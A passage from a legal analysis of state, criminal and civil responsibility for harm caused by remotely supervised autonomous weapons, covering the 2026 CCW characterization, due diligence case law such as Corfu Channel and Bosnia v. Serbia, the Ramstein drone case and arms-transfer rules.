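# Preventive duties and responsibility for harm from remotely supervised autonomous weapons

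## Remote weapons, the people who supervise them, and the duties at issue

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages a target without further human action. Some of these weapons work entirely alone. Others are remotely supervised, meaning that a person monitors them over a communications link, perhaps from another continent, and may be able to stop them. A weapon's supervisor is the person whose job is to watch it and intervene if needed.

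When such a weapon kills the wrong people, it may well be that nobody chose to kill them. The legal argument then depends on whether people did what they should have done earlier to test the weapon, limit the area it could search, and give the supervisor the time and means to call it off. A duty to act against a harm before it happens is called a preventive duty.

Machines have long been used in these decisions. From the late 1950s the American air-defence network SAGE turned radar signals into tracks and showed its operators which defences could reach a target, and the operators gave the order. The American military later fielded weapons that were autonomous in every function of an engagement (CNAS, 2021). The scale has since changed. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a whole command for such weapons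 in September 2026.

### Flying, approving and watching

A person's role during an attack usually follows one of three arrangements. The person may fly the weapon and fire it, the weapon may find a target and wait for the person's approval, or the weapon may attack unless the person vetoes it. If the supervisor is distracted, the attack goes ahead under the third arrangement but not under the second.

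Pilots steer the small first-person-view attack drones used in the war in Ukraine over a video link, which the enemy tries to jam. Both sides therefore fit some drones with software that keeps tracking a target the pilot has marked, so that the drone finishes its dive after the link fails. During those last seconds, no one is flying the drone or can call it back.

Patriot, the American air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode in which the crew must order each launch. In its automatic mode, it engages whatever its computer classes as a threat unless the crew intervenes. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, normally searches, tracks and fires on its own, though a sailor can order it to hold. It also has a manual mode, in which a person must authorise firing. Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends on the mode it is in at the time.

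The Phalanx crew is on the ship with the gun. If a supervisor has the same veto but must use it over a radio link, jamming can prevent them from using it at all. Whether the weapon then carries on, circles or breaks off depends on how its makers and users have set it. Even with a good link, the veto's usefulness is limited by the intervention window, the time between the first sign of an error and the last moment at which anyone can stop the weapon.

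Neither the law nor good sense always requires the most human involvement. The United States, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), argued that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the setting, and that a computer may perform some functions better. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) are much more concerned about weapons that roam freely among civilians after launch, but they also doubt that one rule of control can fit every weapon. A system that shoots down rockets may need less human control than a weapon that looks for targets of opportunity in a town.

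### What states agreed in September 2026

States have argued for more than a decade over which weapons this debate covers, mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts. The Group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a report by consensus, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of states at 128.

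Paragraph 25 contains the report's working characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Such a system consists of at least one weapon and technological components that work together, and it "is capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target, both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Paragraph 25 depends on what a system is capable of, and a weapon that strikes when its supervisor does nothing is plainly capable of striking without intervention, even if someone could have prevented the strike. One can argue that a person with a live veto is operating the system, and that letting an attack run is as much a decision as ordering it. But just before the adoption, the Group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. He added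 that neither the purpose of a system's design nor its primary function matters, and that the Group had considered proposals to use those criteria but had not adopted them. The United Nations' unofficial, machine-made transcript of that meeting shows no delegation disputing him. Still, a chair's understanding is an aid to interpretation and does not bind states as agreed words would.

Older definitions are plainer on the point. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, takes hers from a 2012 directive of the US Defense Department and places "human-supervised" weapons, whose operators can override them, within the autonomous category. Paragraph 25 has no matching clause on supervision. (The American definitions have troubles of their own: Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint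 that no one can agree on what the term means.)

Under subparagraph 25(a), a weapon stays within the characterization if a person merely sets a range of potential targets or their characteristics. It falls outside when the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. A supervisor who stays silent while a weapon selects a truck has not, in any ordinary sense, determined the target. But a state that wanted to keep its weapon outside the characterization would argue that a supervisor who sees the truck on the screen, recognises it and deliberately lets the attack proceed has determined the target, and nothing in the wording clearly refutes that argument.

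The exclusion gives a slightly odd result for the weapons above. The characterization seems to cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, but not when its crew picks out each target and orders each launch. It also leaves out the drone that dives on after jamming, because its pilot chose the target, even though no one can stop it any more. Paragraph 25 sorts weapons by who picks the target, not by who can halt the attack. The ability to halt the attack is at least as important for preventive duties, so the characterization is not enough by itself to determine where those duties apply.

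Delegations disagreed most over the phrase "specific group of targets". In the debate of 31 August (United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), Pakistan pointed out that armed forces define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this district" counted as a specific group, the exclusion would leave the rule with little to cover, and a munition that searches a wide area and selects its own targets would fall outside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, had the same concern. The Chair replied that the phrase covers a grouping that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. On that reading, a system that selects targets from within a class is not excluded.

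Brazil pointed out that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, may be sent to hit one specific target and then search for hours or days while the situation on the ground changes. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only where people also determine the time and circumstances of the engagement. The Chair's understandings of 4 September mention neither time nor circumstances.

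States also disagreed about lethality. Russia, the United States, India and Israel wanted it in the main definition, and China wanted a reference to weapons designed to kill people. Norway replied that designers mostly aim at a physical effect and that design intent is hard to prove. It also objected to any test that can be applied only after the weapon has fired. The adopted wording mentions loss of life as something a weapon is "capable of" causing, which partly satisfies both sides.

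It is also disputed which components count as part of a weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, while the final version refers merely to components "operating together". The Chair held that the meaning is the same, but Aurel Sari, writing on the blog EJIL: Talk! in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is not convinced. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the parts that find, check and strike a target may change from one attack to the next. He argues that the final wording, read literally, may cover equipment that only might contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to give that equipment the legal review required for new weapons.

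Paragraph 25 is not law. France reminded the other delegations on 3 September that the Group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations. The report's other elements, such as those on human control and testing, are not law either, except where they restate existing rules. The existing rules on attacks apply to every weapon, including those outside paragraph 25.

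### Who is involved, and who answers for what

At least five parties have some power over whether a remotely supervised weapon does harm. The developer designs and trains it. Before a state adopts it, a reviewing authority, usually lawyers and engineers within the defence ministry, checks whether its use would be lawful. The commander has authority over the supervisor and over the decision to use the weapon. The supervisor watches the weapon while it operates. There may also be a host state, whose territory another state uses to launch the weapon, control it or relay its signals.

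Boutin writes that commanders can assess a system's reliability before deploying it and can request its technical specifications, while the operators of complex data-driven weapons often have too little information and time to control them meaningfully. If she is right, an inquiry limited to the operator who held the veto would examine the person least able to prevent the harm.

These parties may be held responsible for a death in three legally separate ways. A state that breaches its obligations under international law bears state responsibility, which requires it to stop the breach and make reparation but carries no prison sentence. Criminal responsibility falls on individuals and normally requires a guilty state of mind. Civil liability requires a person or company to compensate the victim under domestic law.

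A single strike shows how they differ. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use. Suppose an army sends a loitering munition to look for military transport, using information from that morning. In the afternoon, the munition selects the bus. The supervisor, who is a thousand kilometres away with several screens to follow, mistakes the passengers for soldiers and does not veto the strike.

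The supervisor and the commander are organs of the state, so their acts and omissions count as the state's own, a rule known as attribution. If it was feasible to check the bus again and nobody did, the state has probably breached its duty to take precautions in attack, and it is responsible even though no one meant to kill civilians. If its forces did everything feasible, the deaths alone may not prove a breach.

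Criminal guilt is much harder to establish. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and the supervisor believed that the passengers were soldiers. Boutin concludes that convicting operators under current law could be very difficult, though she notes an argument, based on the Yugoslavia tribunal's practice, that accepting a known risk to civilians may be enough. The commander might face superior responsibility, which is liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but only if a subordinate committed a crime.

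The families' claim for money is a separate legal question. Immunity may block a suit against the state, but one against the manufacturer might succeed if the recognition software was defective, even if every soldier acted properly. Boutin thinks domestic civil liability fits developers better than criminal law, because prosecuting them for anything short of intentional wrongdoing would come close to scapegoating.

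So a state can be responsible even if no one has committed a crime, and a company can be liable when no state is responsible. If the supervisor had recognised the passengers as civilians and deliberately let them die, the supervisor could be guilty of a crime, and the state would be responsible for that act too. A state can also breach an obligation without harming anyone. For example, if it is required to review new weapons and skips the review, it is in breach before the weapon is used.

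### Preventing harm, and how much effort is enough

The rule against directing attacks at civilians is a duty not to cause harm, and one complies with it by refraining. The duty to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian is a duty to prevent harm, which a person breaches by doing nothing. Preventive duties matter a great deal in remote supervision, since a supervisor with a veto contributes to an attack chiefly by not stopping it.

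Lawyers also distinguish between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. Under an obligation of result, the state must bring about a certain outcome, and good efforts do not excuse failure. For example, the Geneva Conventions require states to enact criminal penalties for grave breaches, and a state complies only if it has such a statute. Under an obligation of conduct, the state must make a proper effort, and it can comply fully even if the harm occurs. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had a clause of this kind, requiring states to take "all appropriate steps" to prevent violations involving these weapons by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction.

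The two distinctions are separate, because some preventive duties require a result and not only effort. The penalties just mentioned, for example, serve to prevent crimes, and the state must actually enact them. But most of the duties that bear on a weapon in flight are obligations of conduct, and for states the usual measure is due diligence, the standard of reasonable effort. What counts as reasonable depends on what the state knew or should have known and on the means it had. The deaths on the bus are therefore grounds for investigating whether the state breached such a duty, but they do not prove a breach by themselves. A court would want to know how old the information was, how many screens the supervisor had to follow, and whether the link gave any real chance to stop the weapon.

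### Armed conflict and law enforcement

The duties that apply also depend on the setting. International humanitarian law governs the conduct of armed conflict. It begins to apply when states use armed force against each other, or when fighting between a government and an organised armed group, or between such groups, becomes sufficiently intense. It covers acts connected with the conflict, but not ordinary police operations in the same country.

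Human rights law applies in peacetime and continues during war, when courts read it together with humanitarian law. In practice, the two bodies of law differ most on lethal force. In war, a soldier may generally attack enemy fighters because of their status, without first trying to arrest them. In law enforcement, as the ICRC sets out, officials may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and it must be proportionate. The ICRC concludes that using autonomous weapons against people in police work would likely be incompatible with those rules. A munition that waits for a certain kind of person and then strikes cannot attempt an arrest first, and a supervisor whose only power is to veto the strike within a few seconds can hardly arrange one.

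## When a state must act to prevent harm

A state answers for its own armed forces more strictly than for anyone else. When its army fires a weapon, the strike is the state's act whatever the defence ministry knew, and the only remaining questions are whether the strike broke a rule and whether that rule requires fault. When another state, an armed group or a company does the harm, the state can be responsible only for its own part in it, usually for helping or failing to step in, and what it knew at the time matters a great deal.

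### Strikes by a state's own forces

The rules on responsibility come mostly from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law that binds all states. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs is attributable to the state, and under Article 7 this holds even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. These articles do not require intent or carelessness. Fault matters only when the particular obligation requires it, as the prohibition of genocide does.

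How this works is less clear when a machine has picked the target. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, notes that the articles attribute only human acts and omissions, so the human conduct that led to the breach must be identified. For air defences in automatic mode, she finds it in the decision to switch the system on and in the limits set for it, because an operator who could abort has very little time and a poor view of what is happening. For software that only recommends targets, the conduct may be the operator's, or that of the people who adopted the software if the operator's control was superficial. A remotely supervised weapon can resemble either case, depending on how long the supervisor has to intervene and what the supervisor can see. Boutin concludes that states face no "responsibility gap", though the relevant conduct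 may be that of people who were not supervising the weapon.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches the same conclusion more directly. The duties in attack fall on those who plan or decide on an attack. A commander who uses a weapon without being able to foresee that it will engage only lawful targets has already broken those duties, and so has the state. Unlike Boutin, Pacholska does not think attribution depends on a causal link between someone's conduct and the harm.

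If a soldier supervising the weapon had two seconds to use a veto and did not, the omission seems to be attributable to the state like any other soldier's omission. But the short time affects whether any rule obliged the soldier to act, since the law does not require the impossible. If no rule did, the inquiry moves to whoever decided that two seconds would be enough.

Boutin and Pacholska also consider treating the weapon itself as an agent of the state, so that its behaviour could be attributed to the state without relying on a human's conduct. Boutin objects that this would support the idea of machines as legal persons. Pacholska proposes it, but only for hypothetical weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation. She thinks it unfair for a commander to face charges when such a weapon passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in the conditions it was tested for. No court has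 adopted the idea, and it may not be needed, since a state can be in breach because its procurement officials tested a weapon badly, even if the commander did nothing wrong. If nobody fell short at any stage, the question is whether the state should pay without fault. States have accepted liability without fault for damage done by their space objects, but not for their machines in general.

Attributing a strike to a state is hard when someone else operates the weapon. If a state gives loitering munitions to an armed group abroad, Article 8 attributes the group's strikes to the state only if the state instructed, directed or controlled them. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, prefers the looser test of "overall control", which the Yugoslavia tribunal used in its 1999 *Tadić* judgment. She argues that it is extremely difficult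 to prove a state directed a particular violation when an opaque algorithm played a part in it. But the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, rejected the overall control test for attribution in 2007. It requires effective control over the operation in which the violations took place. Strikes by groups that a state arms or shelters will therefore seldom be attributable to that state, and claims against it usually have to rest on a duty to prevent or a duty not to assist.

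### Honest mistakes and malfunctions

Attributing a strike to a state does not make the strike unlawful. Pacholska tests this with a hypothetical case. A state guards a base with a gun system that classifies approaching people by criteria such as whether they carry weapons or ignore warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an attack run towards the base carrying machetes for protection, and the system flags them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm hostile intent, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the system fires without that check.

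In her view, the version without a check is a breach because the state did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The version with the sentries is harder to judge because the commander may have taken every feasible precaution. The remaining question is whether the attack broke the separate rule against directing attacks at civilians, known as the principle of distinction, simply because the people turned out to be civilians.

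Some scholars think an attacker can break the basic rule against directing attacks at civilians without intending to. The treaty provision that makes such attacks a grave breach, and thus a crime, requires the attacker to have acted wilfully. The basic rule does not mention wilfulness, so presumably the attacker's state of mind does not matter. Others reply that nobody "directs" an attack at civilians while honestly and reasonably believing them to be fighters. Pacholska finds more support for this second view. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but saw no evidence of an intention to target civilians "or other unlawful conduct". In 2017, the High Court in London described the rule as a prohibition on intentional attacks. New Zealand's military manual says that a commander's decision is not unlawful if a place honestly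 believed to be a military target later proves to be civilian.

The support for this reading is weaker than it looks. The Claims Commission called both indiscriminate and deliberate attacks unlawful, and an attack can be indiscriminate without anyone meaning to hit civilians. The High Court was mainly concerned with what counts as a "serious" violation for the purpose of arms exports, as Pacholska acknowledges. Still, she found no apparent state practice against her reading, and it is probably the better guess at what a court would decide today. She rejects one popular argument for it, that states pay the victims of such mistakes without admitting responsibility. The United States made the same kind of payment after its aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which many regard as a plain violation, so these payments don't show whether a state broke the law.

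If Pacholska is right, it makes no legal difference whether the error began with a sentry or with recognition software. But the mistake must be reasonable. A commander whose munitions have already struck two civilian buses misidentified as troop carriers can hardly claim that a third such mistake is reasonable.

Malfunctions raise a similar problem. Pacholska writes that a simple mechanical failure usually counts as force majeure, an unforeseen event or irresistible force that excuses the breach, whereas a design flaw that the state overlooked may put it in breach of its duty to review new weapons. Lawyers have also traditionally not treated "technical error" as a violation. Recognition software fits these categories badly. When it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, nothing has broken, and the software is doing what its training led it to do. Article 23 of the Commission's articles also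 bars a state from invoking force majeure if it brought about the situation or assumed the risk of it. A state arguably assumes that risk when it fields software with a known error rate.

Pacholska worries that states will abuse the excuse, and she cites UN experts on Yemen to show that this already happens. The experts reported in 2021 that the Saudi-led coalition's investigators frequently blamed technical error for civilian losses, but that the coalition had not apparently changed its procedures afterwards. It can also be very hard to tell a faulty machine from a faulty decision. An American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, the ship's air-defence system functioned as intended, but its display did not show whether the approaching aircraft was climbing or descending, which contributed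 to the crew's belief that the airliner was a military plane. The two governments settled in 1996, so the ICJ never ruled on who or what was at fault.

### What due diligence consists of

When somebody else's weapon causes harm, the usual claim against a state is that it failed to exercise due diligence. This claim has five elements. A rule of law must oblige the state to prevent this kind of harm. The risk must have been grave enough. The state must have known of the risk or had constructive knowledge, which the law ascribes to someone who ought to have known. It must have had some capacity to influence events. And it must have failed to take measures reasonably expected of it.

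People often overlook the legal source of a state's duty to prevent harm. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) describes due diligence as a standard of conduct found in a "patchwork" of separate obligations, each with its own conditions, rather than as one free-standing obligation. Two ICJ cases show the other parts of the duty most clearly.

*Corfu Channel*, decided in 1949, arose when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946 and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but it did not have to, because the Court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory in ways that infringe other states' rights. Britain did have to show that Albania knew about the minefield, which Albania denied.

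The Court refused to presume knowledge from a state's control of its own waters alone, and it left the burden of proof on Britain. But because a state's exclusive control over its territory often prevents the victim from getting direct evidence, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inferences from circumstances, provided that they left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the strait closely and had fired on British cruisers there that May. After the explosions, it did not open the judicial investigation that one would expect from a government taken by surprise. Naval experts whom the Court sent to the coast concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch would have noticed the minelayers at work. The Court decided that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

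Albania should then have warned shipping. Even if someone had laid the mines at the last possible moment, on the night before, the coastal authorities still had almost two hours between sighting the British ships and the first explosion. Saxon quotes the Court's finding that "nothing was attempted by the Albanian authorities to prevent the disaster". Those two hours were in effect an intervention window, and a long one by the standards of a loitering munition.

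In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice held that the murder of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995 was genocide, but that the Bosnian Serb forces who committed it were not acting as organs of Serbia or under its effective control. The Court did not find Serbia complicit either, because nobody had proved that the authorities in Belgrade supplied aid knowing that genocide was about to take place. It nevertheless held that Serbia had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide. Serbia had strong political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb leadership and could hardly have been unaware of the danger, yet it showed no sign of having tried to avert it.

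The Court said that the duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the likely perpetrators, which depends on how far it is from the events and how strong its links with them are. A state cannot defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might have succeeded. But a state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place.

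The two judgments treat knowledge slightly differently. In *Corfu Channel* the Court inferred that Albania actually knew. The words "should normally have learned" in *Bosnia v. Serbia* go further, because they also cover a state that did not find out. Coco and Dias read the *Corfu Channel* rule as covering such constructive knowledge too. The Court warned in 2007 that it was not laying down general law for every duty to prevent, so lawyers who apply its reasoning to weapons are arguing by analogy, even if the analogy is sensible.

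Coco and Dias stress that no state has to do the impossible, but they also think a state must acquire the minimum apparatus of government it needs to comply with its preventive duties. On this view, ignorance would not excuse a state that licenses the export of autonomous weapons but employs nobody who can understand a test report.

### How far the standard rises with the risk

In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on states' obligations in respect of climate change, the ICJ confirmed that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they carry great weight. The care required increases with the risk, which depends on how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. What a state must do also varies with its capabilities, current science and the relevant international standards. The Court called the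 standard for climate change "stringent" because the evidence of grave harm is so strong.

Coco and Dias apply a sliding scale of this kind to AI. Besides the *Corfu Channel* rule, they rely on the "no-harm" principle, under which a state must prevent significant harm from crossing its borders even if the activity causing it is lawful. The principle covers a low probability of disaster as well as a high probability of lesser damage, and a risk alone may be enough to trigger it. They conclude that with lethal autonomous weapons even the slightest chance of error obliges states to take the utmost care. The measures they have in mind include impact assessments, independent audits, training and domestic legislation. They count human oversight as diligence only if the overseer can actually reduce the risk.

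Their argument about knowledge is bolder. They think a state may be taken to know of the harm caused by using AI in situations for which it was not trained, because it is well documented that AI may fail in them. In their example, companies in one state use facial recognition on ethnic groups in another state whom the software was never trained to recognise.

This argument is persuasive when the mismatch is obvious. An export authority that knows a targeting system was trained on desert footage should expect errors when it approves a sale to an army fighting in a city. The argument is much weaker as a general claim, because if knowing that machine learning can fail counted as knowledge of every particular failure, every state would always meet the knowledge requirement. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court similarly declined to infer knowledge from territorial control alone. A claimant would do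 better with evidence about the particular weapon, such as poor test results, earlier misidentifications or a warning from its maker.

Saxon would borrow more from environmental law, using its preventive, precautionary and polluter-pays principles by analogy to determine responsibility for harm from autonomous weapons. He concedes that due diligence is a weaker basis for accountability than a direct breach, since it leaves states more room to test the limits of legality. The analogy has some merit. The no-harm principle is older than modern concern for the environment, and Coco and Dias trace it back to disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. A state may also lawfully operate both factories and autonomous weapons, and both can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee.

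The no-harm principle is hard to apply to attacks in war because an army, unlike a chemical plant that pollutes a river, means to destroy things in another country. Humanitarian law lets it cause some incidental civilian deaths if they are not excessive in relation to the military advantage expected. A ban on significant cross-border harm would therefore rule out most lawful attacks. An attacker also cannot notify and consult the state that its activity will affect, as environmental law would require of the plant's government. The principle works better outside the fighting, because no law of war permits the damage if a weapon on a test range flies over the border, or a munition strays into a neutral country and kills farmers there.

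The sliding scale still applies despite these objections, because reasonable care depends on what is at stake in any field. The word "stringent" is harder to apply to weapons. In the climate opinion it rested on decades of published science that governments have largely accepted, whereas armies publish very little about how often their weapons select the wrong target. Environmental law also contains a separate duty to assess risks in advance, which a state can breach even if no harm follows. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental effects of a road along the Nicaraguan border, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The duty to review new weapons works in much the same way, and it applies directly to the states bound by it, without any analogy to environmental law.

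### Hosting a relay: the Ramstein case

The leading judgment on a host state concerns drones flown by human pilots, who were as far from their targets as any supervisor of an autonomous weapon is likely to be. According to Frau and Brunner's *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026), the US Air Force informed the German defence ministry in April 2010 and November 2011 about a satellite relay station at Ramstein, an American air base in south-western Germany. The station would also help to control armed drones abroad. Germany raised no objection. The Americans steered the drones from the United States through the base. ECCHR, the human rights organisation that backed the case, says in its statement *No responsibility, no consequences* that they could not control their drones over Yemen in real time without the data that passes through Ramstein.

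In August 2012, an American drone strike killed Salem and Waleed bin Ali Jaber in Yemen. Reprieve's *Yemeni drone strike victims take their case to Germany's highest court* describes Salem as an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda days earlier and Waleed, his nephew, as a policeman. Their relatives sued Germany in 2014 to make it stop the use of Ramstein for such strikes.

The administrative court in Cologne dismissed the claim in 2015. In March 2019, the higher court in Münster partly reversed that decision. It examined the legality of the American strikes at length and found, according to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021), important "factual indications" that some past strikes had been unlawful. It ordered the government to take appropriate measures to ensure that the United States used the base for strikes in Yemen only in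 accordance with international law. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the Münster ruling in November 2020 because it found that Germany had already taken sufficient diplomatic steps. The relatives then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on 15 July 2025.

They lost, but the Constitutional Court accepted much of their argument. It held that Germany has a general mandate to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, even in matters that extend abroad. Under certain conditions, this mandate becomes a concrete duty based on the right to life in the Basic Law, the German constitution. The people protected need not be German or live in Germany, and the threat may come from another state.

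One condition is a sufficient connection with German public authority. Courts must assess this on all the facts of the case and find a specific contribution of some weight. The other is a serious danger that the foreign state will systematically violate humanitarian law or human rights that protect life. There must be weighty indications that give real reason to fear such violations, not just a possibility that they will occur. In judging the danger, courts must give considerable weight to the legal opinion of the German authorities responsible for foreign and security policy, if it is defensible.

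The claim failed because the Constitutional Court, relying on the lower courts' findings of fact, saw no serious risk of systematic violations. It also did not consider the United States' criteria for telling fighters from civilians indefensible. It therefore never decided whether the relay station was a sufficient connection. osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reported that the court left open whether Germany had any constitutional responsibility for the strikes. An unlawful strike on the bin Ali Jaber family would not by itself have changed the result, since one violation is not a systematic practice.

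Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) notes that the Constitutional Court accepted for the first time that a duty to protect might exist in a purely foreign case, but criticises the judges for leaving the duty without practical force. The criticism has some merit, because the government that does not want to act also supplies the legal opinion on whether it has to. One can reply that a country needs to speak with one voice in foreign affairs, and that an indefensible opinion carries no weight. But so much of the law on drone strikes is contested that most official opinions about it are defensible.

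The judgment does not settle what international law requires of host states. Jones (2025), in *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case*, reported a ruling that Germany had not breached international law, but the complaint was constitutional, and the German court's conditions do not bind other countries. The requirement of systematic violations appears in neither *Corfu Channel* nor *Bosnia v. Serbia*, and Albania was held responsible in *Corfu Channel* over a single minefield.

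The *Corfu Channel* rule is harder to apply when the host has invited the foreign force in. The rule protects the rights of other states, so if the government of the country under attack has agreed to the strikes, the host can argue that its territory is not being used against that state's rights. The claimant would then have to rely on the rules that protect civilians, which a government cannot waive on their behalf. It is also harder to infer what the host knew. Albania controlled the coast from which its lookouts could see the strait, whereas a visiting air force largely controls what happens inside its own base. Germany had been told what the relay was for, but to learn how the strikes were going it would have had to ask the Americans or rely on outside reports.

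A piloted drone needs a relay's signal to attack, but an autonomous weapon may need it only so that a supervisor can watch and call off the strike. The state hosting the relay could then argue that it contributed little to the killing, because the weapon would have fired anyway. Cutting the signal during an attack might also remove the last means of stopping the strike. Most of the measures the host can reasonably take therefore come before launch. It can ask what the weapon does when the link fails, write conditions into the basing agreement, demand reports on past strikes and withdraw permission for future ones.

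### Supplying the weapon

States have long had duties regarding arms that leave their territory. Saxon recounts that the tribunal in the 1872 *Alabama* arbitration held that Britain had not exercised due diligence as a neutral, because it failed to prevent a warship from being built and armed for the Confederacy. A modern supplier has to consider at least four rules, which differ most in what they require the supplier to have known.

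| Rule | What the supplier must know | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Article 16 on state responsibility | The circumstances that make the recipient's act wrongful (actual knowledge) | The supplier is responsible for its aid |
| Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions | That violations are foreseeable (constructive knowledge is enough) | It must not assist them and, on the wider reading, must try to stop them |
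| Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty | That the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes | It must refuse the transfer |
| Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty | Nothing in advance, since it must itself assess the risk of serious violations | It must refuse if an overriding risk remains |

Suppose a state receives an order for the loitering munition that mistook a bus for military transport. If the state is a party to the Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 applies before anyone has been hurt. The licensing authority must consider how the buyer is likely to use the munition, and a careful one would want to know whether the recognition software has been tested in terrain like the buyer's. When reports of bombed buses arrive, common Article 1 applies because further violations are now foreseeable. Article 16 applies only once the supplier actually knows what the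 buyer is doing and continues to help. Boutin mentions recurrent targeting mistakes as one way an assisting state might acquire that knowledge.

Each rule has a weakness. Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions and must respect them, but states disagree about whether Common Article 1 also requires them to make other states comply, and the United States rejected that reading in 2016. The Arms Trade Treaty does not bind the United States or Russia. It covers listed weapons and, in some cases, their parts, so Boutin says only that it "arguably" covers military AI, and it is doubtful whether it covers software sold on its own. States and scholars also disagree about whether "knowledge" in Article 6 of the treaty includes what a licensing authority should have known.

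The Commission's official commentary narrows Article 16 by adding that the state must have given its aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. Zigane argues that American military aid to Israel meets all the conditions, because UN reports had informed Washington of violations of humanitarian law, including in the use of AI, and because the aid is meant to support Israel's military operations. The reports are good evidence that Washington knew of the violations, but the argument about purpose is weaker, since a government can intend to support a military campaign without intending to support the violations committed during it. Zigane would have a strong case if knowing that violations will continue were enough to prove that intention, but the commentary seems to require more.

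In Germany, the Ramstein judgment may matter more for arms exports than for air bases. Verfassungsblog's *Vertrauen und Vertretbarkeit* (2025) considers it highly relevant to the disputed licences for arms deliveries to Israel. Granting a licence is an official act by a German authority, so a sufficient connection is easier to see there than in a relay station that Germany merely allowed. The claimant would still have to show a serious danger of systematic violations.

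All these rules work badly when the supplier knows more than the user. Suppose a manufacturer warns its own government that a munition confuses buses with troop carriers, and neither tells the buyer. If the buyer's commander then makes an honest and reasonable mistake, the strike may not be unlawful, on Pacholska's reading. There would then be no wrongful act for the supplier to assist under Article 16, and no war crime for Article 6 to prevent. Boutin argues that states have their own duties from the design stage onwards. On her reading of common Article 1 and human rights law, a state that develops a weapon must ensure that the weapon can comply with humanitarian law, and continuing with one that has been shown unable to comply is itself a failure of diligence. States must also regulate the companies within their jurisdiction. Her argument would cover the supplier that kept quiet, but no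 international court has yet applied it to an autonomous weapon.

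## The duty to protect life and people at the far end of a remote link

States owe the duty in *Corfu Channel* to one another, so the family of someone killed by a weapon cannot invoke it themselves. Human rights treaties do give families a claim. The European Convention on Human Rights covers 46 states, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg issues binding judgments on it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers more than 170, including the United States and Russia. The UN Human Rights Committee, which supervises the Covenant, issues interpretations that are influential but not binding.

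Both treaties require a state not to kill people unlawfully and to take reasonable steps to keep them alive. These duties normally extend only to people within the state's jurisdiction, and it is not clear that this includes a person struck from another continent.

### What the authorities knew and could have done

The usual test for the duty to protect life comes from a case about a fatal shooting in London. Paul Paget-Lewis, a schoolteacher, became fixated on a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The police looked into graffiti about the boy and vandalism at the family's home but did not charge Paget-Lewis over either. On 7 March 1988 he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father.

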